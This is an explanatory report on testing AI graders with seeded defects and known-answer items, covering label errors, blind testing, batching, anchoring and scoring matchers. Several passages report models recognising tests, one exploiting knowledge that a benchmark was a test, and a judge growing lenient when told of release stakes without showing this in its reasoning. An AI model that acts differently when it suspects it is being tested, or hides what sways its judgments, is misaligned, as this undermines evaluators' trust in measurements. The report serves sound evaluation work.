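Many known-answer items have no clean parent, so their verdicts must be established another way. In mathematics, the strongest evidence is a machine-checked proof, in which every step is written in a formal language such as Lean and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. This leaves practically no doubt about the formal statement, but a person must still check that it means the same as the original question. If the item is a proof in ordinary English, the translator may also have filled a gap in it, so the formal proof can pass even though the original is incomplete.

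A failed test proves that a program is flawed, as long as the test itself is right, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an untried input. For its programming collection, *FindTheFlaws* kept a damaged program only if the existing tests exposed a bug. Two programmers then judged each program, damaged or sound. In 32 of 650 cases they disagreed with each other or with the recorded label, and a university lecturer decided. *FindTheFlaws* also dropped two problems whose output depended on the version of Python.

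An answer calculated from a formula can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. MedCalc is a test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an automated audit that flagged 279 of MedCalc's 1,047 recorded answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Some of these answers used the wrong facts from the notes, and others combined the facts wrongly. Recalculating an answer won't reveal a mistake if the check repeats it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that a reference answer shares with the program meant to verify it.

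People can dispute an answer even when it is based on a formal grammar. *FindTheFlaws* includes 48 questions about Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar that a computer can check. Each question paired a sentence that a parser had accepted with a scrambled version. An experienced speaker objected to 18 questions, arguing that both sentences broke a rule. Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

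### Agreement among experts

For most other work, experts certify the recorded answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges with experience of elite mathematics competitions mark 5,062 AI-written proofs correct or incorrect. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% per judge.

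That figure assumes that judges are equally likely to err on sound and flawed proofs, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Suppose that all disagreements arose this way. Let *w* be the true share of flawed proofs and *q* the chance that a judge misses the flaw in one. The judges marked 57% of the proofs incorrect, so *w*(1 − *q*) = 0.57. Two judges would disagree on 2*wq*(1 − *q*) of all proofs, which equals 2*q* × 0.57. Setting this to 0.096 gives *q* = 0.084 and *w* = 0.62. Flawed proofs marked correct would then make up *wq*, or about 5%, of all proofs. Since the judges marked only 43% correct, about 12% of the proofs marked correct would be flawed, and almost none of those marked incorrect would be sound. The true figure could be higher than 12%, because two judges who both overlook a subtle error agree with each other.

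Other projects routinely use more than one reader. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test with university-level proofs, gave each problem to two experts where possible and had a third settle disagreements. This corrects a mistake made by one expert, but not a mistake that both make.

Experts agree less when they have to make finer distinctions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) seeded errors into 48 competition proofs, and two experts then marked each proof from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%.

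Ospanov and colleagues also had a language model insert errors meant to lower the mark by a set number of points, and had two experts check 50 of the results. The experts' marks were never more than one point apart, but the recorded mark differed from theirs by more than one point in about 17% of cases, so it was probably wrong in those.

Labels for the kind of error can also be wrong. A full human review of *ATBench* (2026), a safety test built from records of AI agents at work, changed only five verdicts of safe or unsafe but revised 165 labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure or the harm. A team that wants detection rates for each kind of error needs to check those labels as well as the verdicts.

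One response to disagreement is to discard the doubtful items. For a collection of surgical arguments in *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians reviewed 2,383 sentences. When only one objected to a sentence, the researchers labelled it ambiguous and left it out of the scoring, which removed 479 sentences (20%). The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the test is probably easier without the sentences the clinicians disagreed on.

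Votes by AI models are a cheaper substitute for expert review. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human reviewers found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that had received eight "no error" votes out of eight, and in 30% of those that had received seven. Such votes are especially weak evidence when the answer key will be used to test a grader, because if the grader misses the same errors as the voters, its wrong verdicts will match the key and be scored as correct.

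### Errors in published answer keys

Known-answer items taken from a published benchmark also need checking. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 benchmark items (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks, and about half of the removals were for a wrong recorded answer. The audit could not find faults in items that all of its chosen models answered correctly, so the true share of faulty items may be higher.

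Some benchmarks are much worse. BIRD tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of a random sample of 200 BIRD tasks, which found 68 wrong (34%). BIRD's team had published corrections in November 2025, but these left 47 of the 68 unchanged. One round of corrections often isn't enough. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 16 more invalid questions in two mathematics tests that other researchers had already revised.

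Choosing hard items raises the share of recorded answers that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong, and a strong model gives the true answer 95% of the time. Its correct answers will conflict with about 48 of the wrong records, and its mistakes will conflict with about 48 of the 950 correct ones. If a tester keeps only the items that the model "fails", about half of the recorded answers will be wrong, compared with 5% in the full set.

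ImageNet-Hard is a set of pictures that models tend to get wrong. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42–48% of the apparent errors made by the five most accurate models were on pictures with a suspect label.

The medical collection in *FindTheFlaws* may have the same trouble. The researchers chose its 319 exam questions so that GPT-4 disagreed with the official answer on 80% of them. Two clinicians then answered each question, taking a median of 29 minutes, and neither gave the official answer on 97 questions. The researchers marked these questions unreliable and left them out of their results. They could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the official answers were wrong, or British and American practice differed.

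The same danger applies when a tester filters seeds for difficulty, as OpenAI did with its contractors' bugs. A harmless edit will usually pass the filter because it contains no defect to find.

### What a wrong key does to the score

Let *S* be the grader's true sensitivity, *F* its false-alarm rate, and *e* the share of items labelled flawed that are in fact sound. The grader flags the flawed items at the rate *S* and the mislabelled ones at the rate *F*, so the tester measures

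measured sensitivity = (1 − *e*) × *S* + *e* × *F*.

With *S* = 0.80, *F* = 0.10 and *e* = 0.10, this comes to 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. For the team's 150 seeds, the expected numbers are:

| | Grader flags it | Grader accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed, really flawed | 108 | 27 | 135 |
| Labelled flawed, really sound | 1.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| **What the team counts** | **109.5** | **40.5** | **150** |

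A third of the apparent misses come from errors in the answer key, so the team should reread each item the grader accepted before counting it as a miss. Rereading matters more as the grader improves. With *S* = 0.99, *F* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.05, wrong labels account for about 84% of the apparent misses, and even a perfect grader could not score above 1 − *e*.

Wrong labels on the sound items raise the measured false-alarm rate if the grader flags flawed items more often than sound ones. When a share *f* of the items labelled sound are flawed, the measured rate is (1 − *f*) × *F* + *f* × *S*, where *F* is the true false-alarm rate and *S* is the true sensitivity. If a share *e* of the items labelled flawed are also sound, the measured sensitivity minus the measured false-alarm rate is (1 − *e* − *f*) × (*S* − *F*). With *e* and *f* both at 0.10, a true difference of 0.70 shrinks to 0.56.

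These formulas assume that the grader treats a mislabelled item like any other item of its true kind, which will sometimes be false. The grader will probably flag a harmless seed with a comment describing a bug more often than ordinary sound code, so the measured sensitivity will fall by less than the formulas predict. The grader will probably also overlook a flaw that the experts overlooked.

### A certificate for the test set

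Chemists expect a reference value to come with its uncertainty. The certificate for a reference serum might give its cholesterol as 5.00 ± 0.06 millimoles per litre with about 95% confidence, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 0.03. If the laboratory's own measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.04, the combined uncertainty is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and doubling that gives a 95% range of ±0.10. A reading of 5.15 is therefore evidence of a fault, but 5.08 is within the expected range. The certificate also records how the producer established the value, what the material is for and when it expires.

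An answer key usually labels each item only "flawed" or "sound", with no way to record uncertainty. Some keys are starting to record it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* notes that HLE-Verified, a checked edition of the difficult exam Humanity's Last Exam, separates verified, revised and uncertain items.

The code team could write a certificate for its own set. For each seed, the certificate would record the exposing input, the right and wrong results, and who confirmed that the request covers that input. It would also give an estimate of *e* for the whole set. If an outside programmer checked 50 random seeds and found two of them harmless, the estimate would be 4%, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 14%. If the grader flagged 73% of all the seeds and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, solving the formula for *S* over that range gives a true sensitivity between 73% and 83%, before allowing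 for any other uncertainty. Checking all 150 seeds would remove most of that range.

The certificate also needs a date. One of the team's seeds calls `statistics.count_above`, which does not exist in Python's library. If a later version adds a function of that name that does what the seed needs, the seed will become correct but still be labeled as flawed.

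## Presenting the items so that the grader treats them as ordinary work

A test with a correct answer key still misleads if the grader handles the test items differently from its ordinary work. Forensic laboratories have this problem with the proficiency tests they take to keep their accreditation. The samples usually come from an outside vendor, and most of the tests are declared, meaning the analysts know which samples are test samples. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that declared samples differ from casework in packaging, paperwork and distribution, and that analysts may behave differently when working on them. The measured accuracy may therefore be too high.

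*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* gives examples of special treatment. Some laboratories measure a declared test sample several times and report the average, though they measure ordinary samples once. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.04, averages of four have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the test results are more precise than the results customers get. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments for the test.

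A tester can easily have an AI grader check test items more thoroughly than live answers. Suppose the grader has a 70% chance of catching a certain flaw each time it reads an answer. A tester who runs it three times on each test item and takes the majority verdict will measure a catch rate of 78%, if the runs are independent. If live answers get only one run, the grader's actual catch rate is still 70%.

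In a blind test, the analysts don't know which samples are the test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory runs blind tests in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how each section receives evidence, then made up cases and submitted them as real ones. These cases test the whole process, including the handling of evidence before an analyst sees it.

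Declared tests are still useful. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, where passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing undermines any claim to accuracy.

### What rarity does to human searchers

Airports test baggage screeners during live work. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener who reports the threat is told at once that it wasn't real. Screeners whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must take more training. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well the system works. Some of the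 images also look wrong, which could make the system less effective. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of them for visible artifacts.

Real threats are extremely rare, and people miss rare things more often. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) showed this effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. The frequency of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in baggage. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more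 than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Psychologists separate the two by converting the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* to positions on a normal curve, *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*):

- discrimination, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
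- criterion, *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Researchers usually call *d′* "sensitivity", but in this report that word means the hit rate. A searcher with a *d′* of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of other items. If the criterion rises to 0.5 and the searcher's ability stays the same, the hit rate drops to 69% and the false alarm rate to 7%.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare (1–30% of trials) with one where they were common (40–60%). People used a much stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Rarity had no clear effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets. The shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller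 studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but there is little doubt about its direction.

Known-answer items can change how people search. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T or an O among similar letters, with each target appearing on 10% of the ordinary trials. In one block, they added 50 extra trials that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. The researchers also ran the experiment with the letters swapped. In a later experiment, 80% of the extra targets were one letter. Students' detection rate for that letter on ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, whether or not they were told if their answers were right. The extra trials had apparently made that letter seem more common.

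People who are shown seeded defects may get better at detecting the seeded kinds without getting better at detecting other kinds. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in paid contests for labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. In the other two thirds, the proportion of cancerous cells stayed at 20% throughout. When 20% of the known-answer cells were also cancerous, individual participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When 50% of the known-answer cells were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

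### How an AI grader could learn the error rate

Some causes of human misses probably don't apply to an AI grader. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses that people can correct when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A grader that receives each item in a separate call doesn't get bored over a shift, as radar operators did in the 1940s. It also has no memory of earlier items, so it can't notice from them that errors have become rare or common, though it can get that information in other ways.

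The prompt may state the error rate. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the effect of a stated rate on six language models that judged whether a text was by a human or an AI. The models had not yet had post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 0.42 to 1.73, depending on the model, and *d′* by at most 0.30. In the example above, a criterion shift of 0.5 lowered sensitivity by 15 points.

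*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found a much smaller effect in finished models. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini decided which of 6,642 studies to include in five literature reviews. Adding a sentence with the true inclusion rate changed 0.9–2.3% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 0.5–6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. Stating the true rate is a milder change than moving from 20% to 80%, so the results may not conflict. A tester can avoid the issue by stating an error rate only if the live prompt does.

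Batching is a bigger problem. To save money, developers often put many items in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. When Hida and colleagues put 20 studies in each prompt, 5.6–26.7% of Llama's decisions changed. Llama included more studies in the four reviews where few belonged, and far fewer in the one where about half did. Batching may have shifted the share of studies included in each batch towards a moderate level, though only one review had a high share.

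Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, show that the other items in a batch can affect how an item is graded. They graded the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25, using five small open models. Reshuffling the batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on harmful comments and on students' short answers, although overall agreement with human labels stayed close to that of one-at-a-time grading. One model marked a student's correct answer as correct when it was alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third, with high confidence each time. For four larger models, reshuffling changed 6–15% of the decisions.

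A verdict can also depend on the one before it. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. If this also happens in the team's grader, rejecting a seeded answer will make it more lenient towards the next ordinary answer. Deleting the seeded answer afterwards would not reverse any change to the ordinary answer's verdict.

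Stored history raises the same difficulty, because some systems keep earlier scores and show them to the grader when it assesses a revised answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges a random low score, presented as an earlier judge's, and concluded that such scores compromise the judge's independence. A grader that sees what it recorded about the clean parent may therefore treat the seeded answer differently.

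### Whether models recognise tests

A grader might also recognise a test item from the item itself. Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI systems at work came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they think about the question unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

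Anthropic reported a case close to seeding in 2024. While searching a text for a planted passage, Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The passage presumably stood out from the text around it, as a badly made seed would.

The models in *EvalDetectBench* sorted records into tests and real use but did not grade the work in them, so the results don't show whether a grader notices seeded items and treats them more strictly. The nearest evidence on graders is in *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which had three AI judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe and sometimes added a sentence to the prompt about what would happen to the model that wrote them. The largest effect came from telling a DeepSeek judge that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. The judge then labeled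 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe, compared with 33.1% under the neutral prompt. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in this judge's written reasoning for any of 4,560 judgments.

That drop is the largest of 72 comparisons, and the judge ran at a setting that adds some randomness to its answers, so the typical effect is smaller. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 as lenient, which includes cases with no change, but most of the changes were toward leniency. A tester who adds a harmless-looking line such as "this is a calibration run" may be testing a slightly different grader from the one in use, and the difference may not show in the grader's reasoning.

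### Mixing the items into live work

Suppose 1,000 AI-written answers now reach the code team every week, and about 100 of them are flawed. The team has its 150 seeded answers and their 150 clean parents. It could present them like this:

1. Send every item through the same entry point as live answers, with the same prompt, grader version, settings and tools, and the same number of runs.
2. Give each answer its own call if the live system does.
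3. Add 30 seeded answers and 30 parents a week for five weeks, at random times.
4. Never put a seeded answer and its parent in the same prompt, or in a history that the grader can read.
5. Keep the list of seeds where the grader can't reach it.

Adding all 300 items in one week would raise the share of flawed answers from 10% to 19%, while adding 60 a week would raise it only to about 12%. A grader without memory won't detect the increase in either case, but the people who check its flags might, and the experiments on human searchers suggest that the checkers' standards would shift.

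The fourth rule matters because a grader that sees two nearly identical functions side by side could find the changed line without understanding what it does. For the same reason, the team should give the two versions to different people if anyone checks the grader's verdicts by hand.

If the live system grades in batches, the team should first run each batch as usual and use those verdicts. The team can then rerun the batch with a seeded answer replacing one ordinary answer, and keep only the verdict on the seeded answer. This requires an extra call per seed but does not affect the live verdicts.

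The items must also look like live answers. Short functions are easier to certify as sound, so the team may have unintentionally picked parents that are shorter than usual. It should compare their lengths with those of live answers and replace some parents if the lengths differ much. The editing tool can also leave traces. For example, a program that parses Python and prints it again usually drops the comments, so seeded answers made this way will lack comments that their parents may have. The team can avoid this difference by editing the original text directly or by passing the parents through the same program.

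### Checking that the seeds blend in

The team can ask people or a trained classifier to tell seeded answers from ordinary ones, as OpenAI did with its contractors' bugs. It is better to compare seeded answers with naturally flawed ones, because a good classifier might otherwise succeed simply by finding the defects. If the team has too few naturally flawed answers, it can use the seeding tool to make harmless edits and test whether anyone can tell the edited answers from untouched ones.

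A reader who guesses on 40 pairs has only about a 4% chance of picking the seeded answer 26 or more times, so a score that high suggests that the seeds are recognisable. A lower score is only weak evidence that they aren't, because a reader who picks the seeded answer correctly 60% of the time would still score below 26 about two times in three.

The grader's own model, in a separate session, can also judge whether the items look like ordinary work. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this method on simulated safety tests of whole AI systems in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They showed a model one record of a test and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A perfect imitation would be picked half the time, but ordinary simulated tests were picked 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% with GPT-5.5. Repeatedly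 revising the simulation using the model's own criticisms raised these figures to 26% and 6%. In coding tests, using the software and instructions of a real coding agent also helped.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for seeded defects, since a one-line change to a real answer leaves much less to fake than a whole simulated conversation. But when the tests were revised for realism, they tended to drift from what they were meant to test. Similarly, a model that makes a seeded answer look more natural may repair the defect unnoticed, so the team should rerun the input that exposes the defect after every revision.

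### Leaks and replacements

A grader may catch a seeded defect because it has seen the original. If the original is a published program or paper, it may have been in the grader's training data, or a grader with web access may find it and compare the two. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public test of web research, as a case of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task was a test.

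Removing web access would prevent some of this, but the test would no longer match live work. Unpublished answers make better parents, ideally ones written after the grader's training data ends. If the team must use published material, it can block the original's address and check the grader's search log for attempts to find it. If a code grader can access the team's repository, the parent must not be in the version history.

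Sending items to a grader run by another company exposes them too, so the team should check whether that company may train on them. Some test makers put a unique string in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. That string belongs in the stored file, not in the text the grader reads, where it would reveal that the item is a test.

The team should retire an item once it has appeared in public, once somebody has used it to improve the grader's prompt, or once it no longer resembles live work, for instance because a newer model now writes the answers. Leaks can be hard to see directly, so it helps to replace some seeds regularly and compare the grader's catch rates on old and new ones. If the grader catches 45 of 50 old seeds and 35 of 50 new ones made by the same method, the difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 35. Either the old seeds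 have leaked or the new ones are harder. The team can check whether the new ones are harder by giving both sets to an unrelated grader that has seen neither.

### Taking the seeds out again

In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on the X-ray screen, but it was a projected test image. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, she pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but nothing happened. Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) adds that staff then searched the bags by hand and found nothing. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and no planes left for more than an hour.

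The code team also faces the opposite danger, that the grader may accept a seeded answer, which then goes to a user as working code. The team must remove all seeded answers and their parents before anyone uses the results to send out code, report an acceptance rate or train a model. The safest method is to release only answers whose identifier matches a real request, because deleting everything on a list of seeds would let broken code through if the list were incomplete. The team should also count the answers each week. If 1,060 went in and 60 were tests, exactly 1,000 should come out.

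## Scoring the grader and stating the uncertainty

The code team now has the grader's verdicts on 150 seeded answers and their 150 clean parents. Before it can calculate a detection rate, it has to decide what counts as catching a defect. The options run from loose to strict:

- The grader gives the seeded answer a lower score than its parent.
- The grader flags the seeded answer, for any reason.
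- The grader points to the right place.
- The grader describes the right defect.

### From a lower score to a correct description

If a grader scores the seeded copy lower than the original, that is weak evidence that it detected the defect, because many graders give slightly different scores to the same answer on different runs. A grader that can't detect the defect would still score the seeded copy lower in up to half of the pairs. Live answers also have no original to compare them with, so a drop from 9 to 8 makes no difference if the team accepts everything above 7.

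Scores can also be too uniform to reveal an error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers' average scores ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, but the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. One planted error is unlikely to change a score that barely separates bad papers from good ones. Alharbi therefore ignored the scores when testing the models on 145 planted errors, and counted an error as detected only if the written review identified both where it was and what was wrong. The models detected 12.1% with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check numbers and figures.

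Counting the seeded answers that the grader flags makes sense if it only accepts or rejects answers, though it may flag some for reasons unrelated to the defect. If a programmer will use the grader's comments to repair the answer, the team should count a flag only when the comment correctly locates or describes the defect.

The team also has to decide which of the grader's outputs to score. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) describe an agent that reads a paper section by section and logs claims, questions and notes. It then writes a review in which every strength and weakness must cite entries in the log. They tested it on three altered versions of each of 115 papers. Each version had one error: an exaggerated finding, a changed result, or a conclusion that no longer fitted its result. The final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors.

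The researchers then read the logs and reviews for 150 of the missed errors, 50 of each type. In 44% of the missed conclusion errors, the agent had recorded the problem in its log but filled the review with other weaknesses. The reviews mentioned 27% of the conclusion errors, so counting the log as well would raise detection for that type to about 59% (0.27 + 0.44 × 0.73). An author who receives only the review learns about 27% of these errors, but the higher figure is useful to the developers because it means that better selection of log entries could recover many of the misses.

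### Matching findings to planted defects

If the grader gets credit only for describing the planted defect correctly, each of its findings has to be compared with the record of that defect. This procedure is called a matcher. A person can do it for 150 answers, but larger tests usually rely on a program.

The simplest programs compare locations and keywords. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had AI models review them. The matcher compared each finding with each planted error and gave it points:

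- 3 points for the right line number, or 1 point for a line within five of it
- up to 4 points for keywords, in proportion to the share of the error's recorded keywords that the finding contained
- 1 point for the right type of error

A finding with at least 2 points counted as a detection. Song acknowledges that the right line number is enough, whatever the finding says about that line. For example, one version of `percent_late` divides by `len(times)` instead of `len(kept)` on line 6. A complaint that line 6 should round to two decimal places would earn 3 points and count as detecting this error. A correct explanation that gave no line number and used a quarter of the keywords would earn only 1 point, or 2 if it also named the right type.

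Keyword matching also depends on language. In one run, 20 of the 30 reviews from one set-up were in English, while the recorded keywords were in Korean, so the matcher may have missed correct findings. Song did not check the matcher's decisions by hand.

A program can instead convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. This handles synonyms and translation better, but it is less good at telling a correct statement from its reverse, for example "divides by the full list instead of the remaining times" from "divides by the remaining times instead of the full list".

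Many recent studies use a second language model as the matcher. Zubeldia and colleagues had models from three companies vote on whether each review had found each planted error, and sent doubtful cases to a model that could read the whole paper. The first votes were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. That suggests the models are consistent, but all three could make the same mistake, and a person checked the matching for only one paper. Alharbi rechecked 63 of his matcher's decisions and agreed with 92.1%. Fang and colleagues checked 50 and found that 88% of the reported matches were correct. The false matches typically involved vague comments. For example, the matcher could count a general request to discuss how widely a result applies as finding that a specific claim had no support.

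The strictness of the matcher can change which grader scores higher. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested review systems on papers withdrawn by their authors, using the stated reason for withdrawal as the known error. When the review had to match the reason exactly, AI Reviewer detected 9.0% of the errors and AgentReview 5.7%. When a similar concern was enough, AI Reviewer detected 13.7% and AgentReview 18.5%.

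Neither standard is obviously right. One author withdrew a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and a review complained that the proofs of Lemmas 7 and 9 were unconvincing. The strict matcher rejected the review's complaint as a match, though it would have led the author to the right lemma.

### Correcting for the matcher's mistakes

A tester who knows how often the matcher errs can correct the detection rate. Let *p* be the true share of planted defects that the grader describes, *a* the matcher's hit rate (the share of correct descriptions that it recognises), and *b* its false-match rate (the share of undetected defects that it wrongly counts as detected). Then

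observed rate = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

In their main experiment, Teo and colleagues planted contradictions in 257 papers and used OpenAI's o3 model as the matcher. It recognised 86.8% of the contradictions that their review system had correctly described. On papers with no planted contradictions, it reported a false match 0.1% of the time. The review system's observed detection rate for contradictions of a paper's main claims was just over 70%. With *a* = 0.868 and *b* = 0.001, the corrected rate is 0.699 / 0.867, or about 81%.

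That figure is rough for two reasons. First, a false match is probably more likely on an altered paper, where a review may criticise the altered paragraph for some other reason. If *b* were 0.10, the corrected rate would be 78%. Second, the 70% counts a contradiction as found if any of four reviews described it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a correction needs error rates measured at the same level as the observed rate. A hit rate measured on single reviews would be too low for a set of four, because when several reviews describe a contradiction, the matcher can detect it in any of them.

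The matcher's error rates are estimates too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether comments from different reviewers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a matcher with those results gave an observed rate of 70%, the corrected rate would be about 80%. But 61 of 70 is consistent with a true hit rate from 77% to 94%, and that alone puts the corrected rate anywhere between 74% and 91%. The researchers allowed for this by redrawing both the papers and the calibration results at random 10,000 times and applying the formula each time.

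A small calibration set can leave the corrected result too uncertain to support a conclusion. One comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 calibration items for each of two groups and found a corrected difference of 3 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to +20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when *a* and *b* are close together. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five points.

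The hit rate can also differ between graders, for instance if one writes tersely and another at length. Anyone comparing graders should therefore calibrate the matcher on each grader's output.

### Findings that nobody planted

An item may contain defects besides the planted one. Song's answer key listed only planted errors, so a correct report of any other defect counted as a false alarm. By that measure, only 21–35% of findings were correct on average, depending on the set-up. The true share could be much higher, because an AI model had written the original work and nobody had independently checked it for other faults. Suppose a grader reports four problems in a seeded answer: the planted one, two real ones that were already there, and one that doesn't exist. Under the key, 25% of its findings would count as correct, when 75% actually are.

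Zubeldia and colleagues avoided much of this by having the systems review unaltered papers too, and then checking each clear complaint. They checked numerical and mathematical complaints with calculations and the rest with panels of models, and classed each as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. For every system except two small ones, fewer than 9% of the complaints in astrophysics were clearly false. Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

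These percentages are shares of complaints, whereas the false-alarm rate is a share of sound items, so one can rise while the other falls. On the machine-learning papers, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9 and its total complaints from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

The code team should read every flag on a clean parent. If the grader has found a real defect, the team should remove the pair from the results.

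### Faults that the judge could not see

A simple count of flags needs no matcher, but it can credit a judge with catching faults it could not see, as happened with the judges that read only a medical agent's final answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, traced the sources of such false credit in a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check eligibility. It then either refunds exactly the authorised amount or passes the case on, and replies to the customer. A fixed script does all this correctly, but the software doesn't enforce the procedure, so it will issue a refund even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility.

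A program makes each faulty run by editing one step of a correct run and replaying it, so every response from the software is genuine. Mohammadi made 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types and mixed them with 100 correct runs. Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, then judged all 400 runs in two set-ups. It received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply in the first, and every step with an instruction to check each one in the second.

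| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply only: faults flagged | Reply only: paired discrimination | Every step: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 1.00 |
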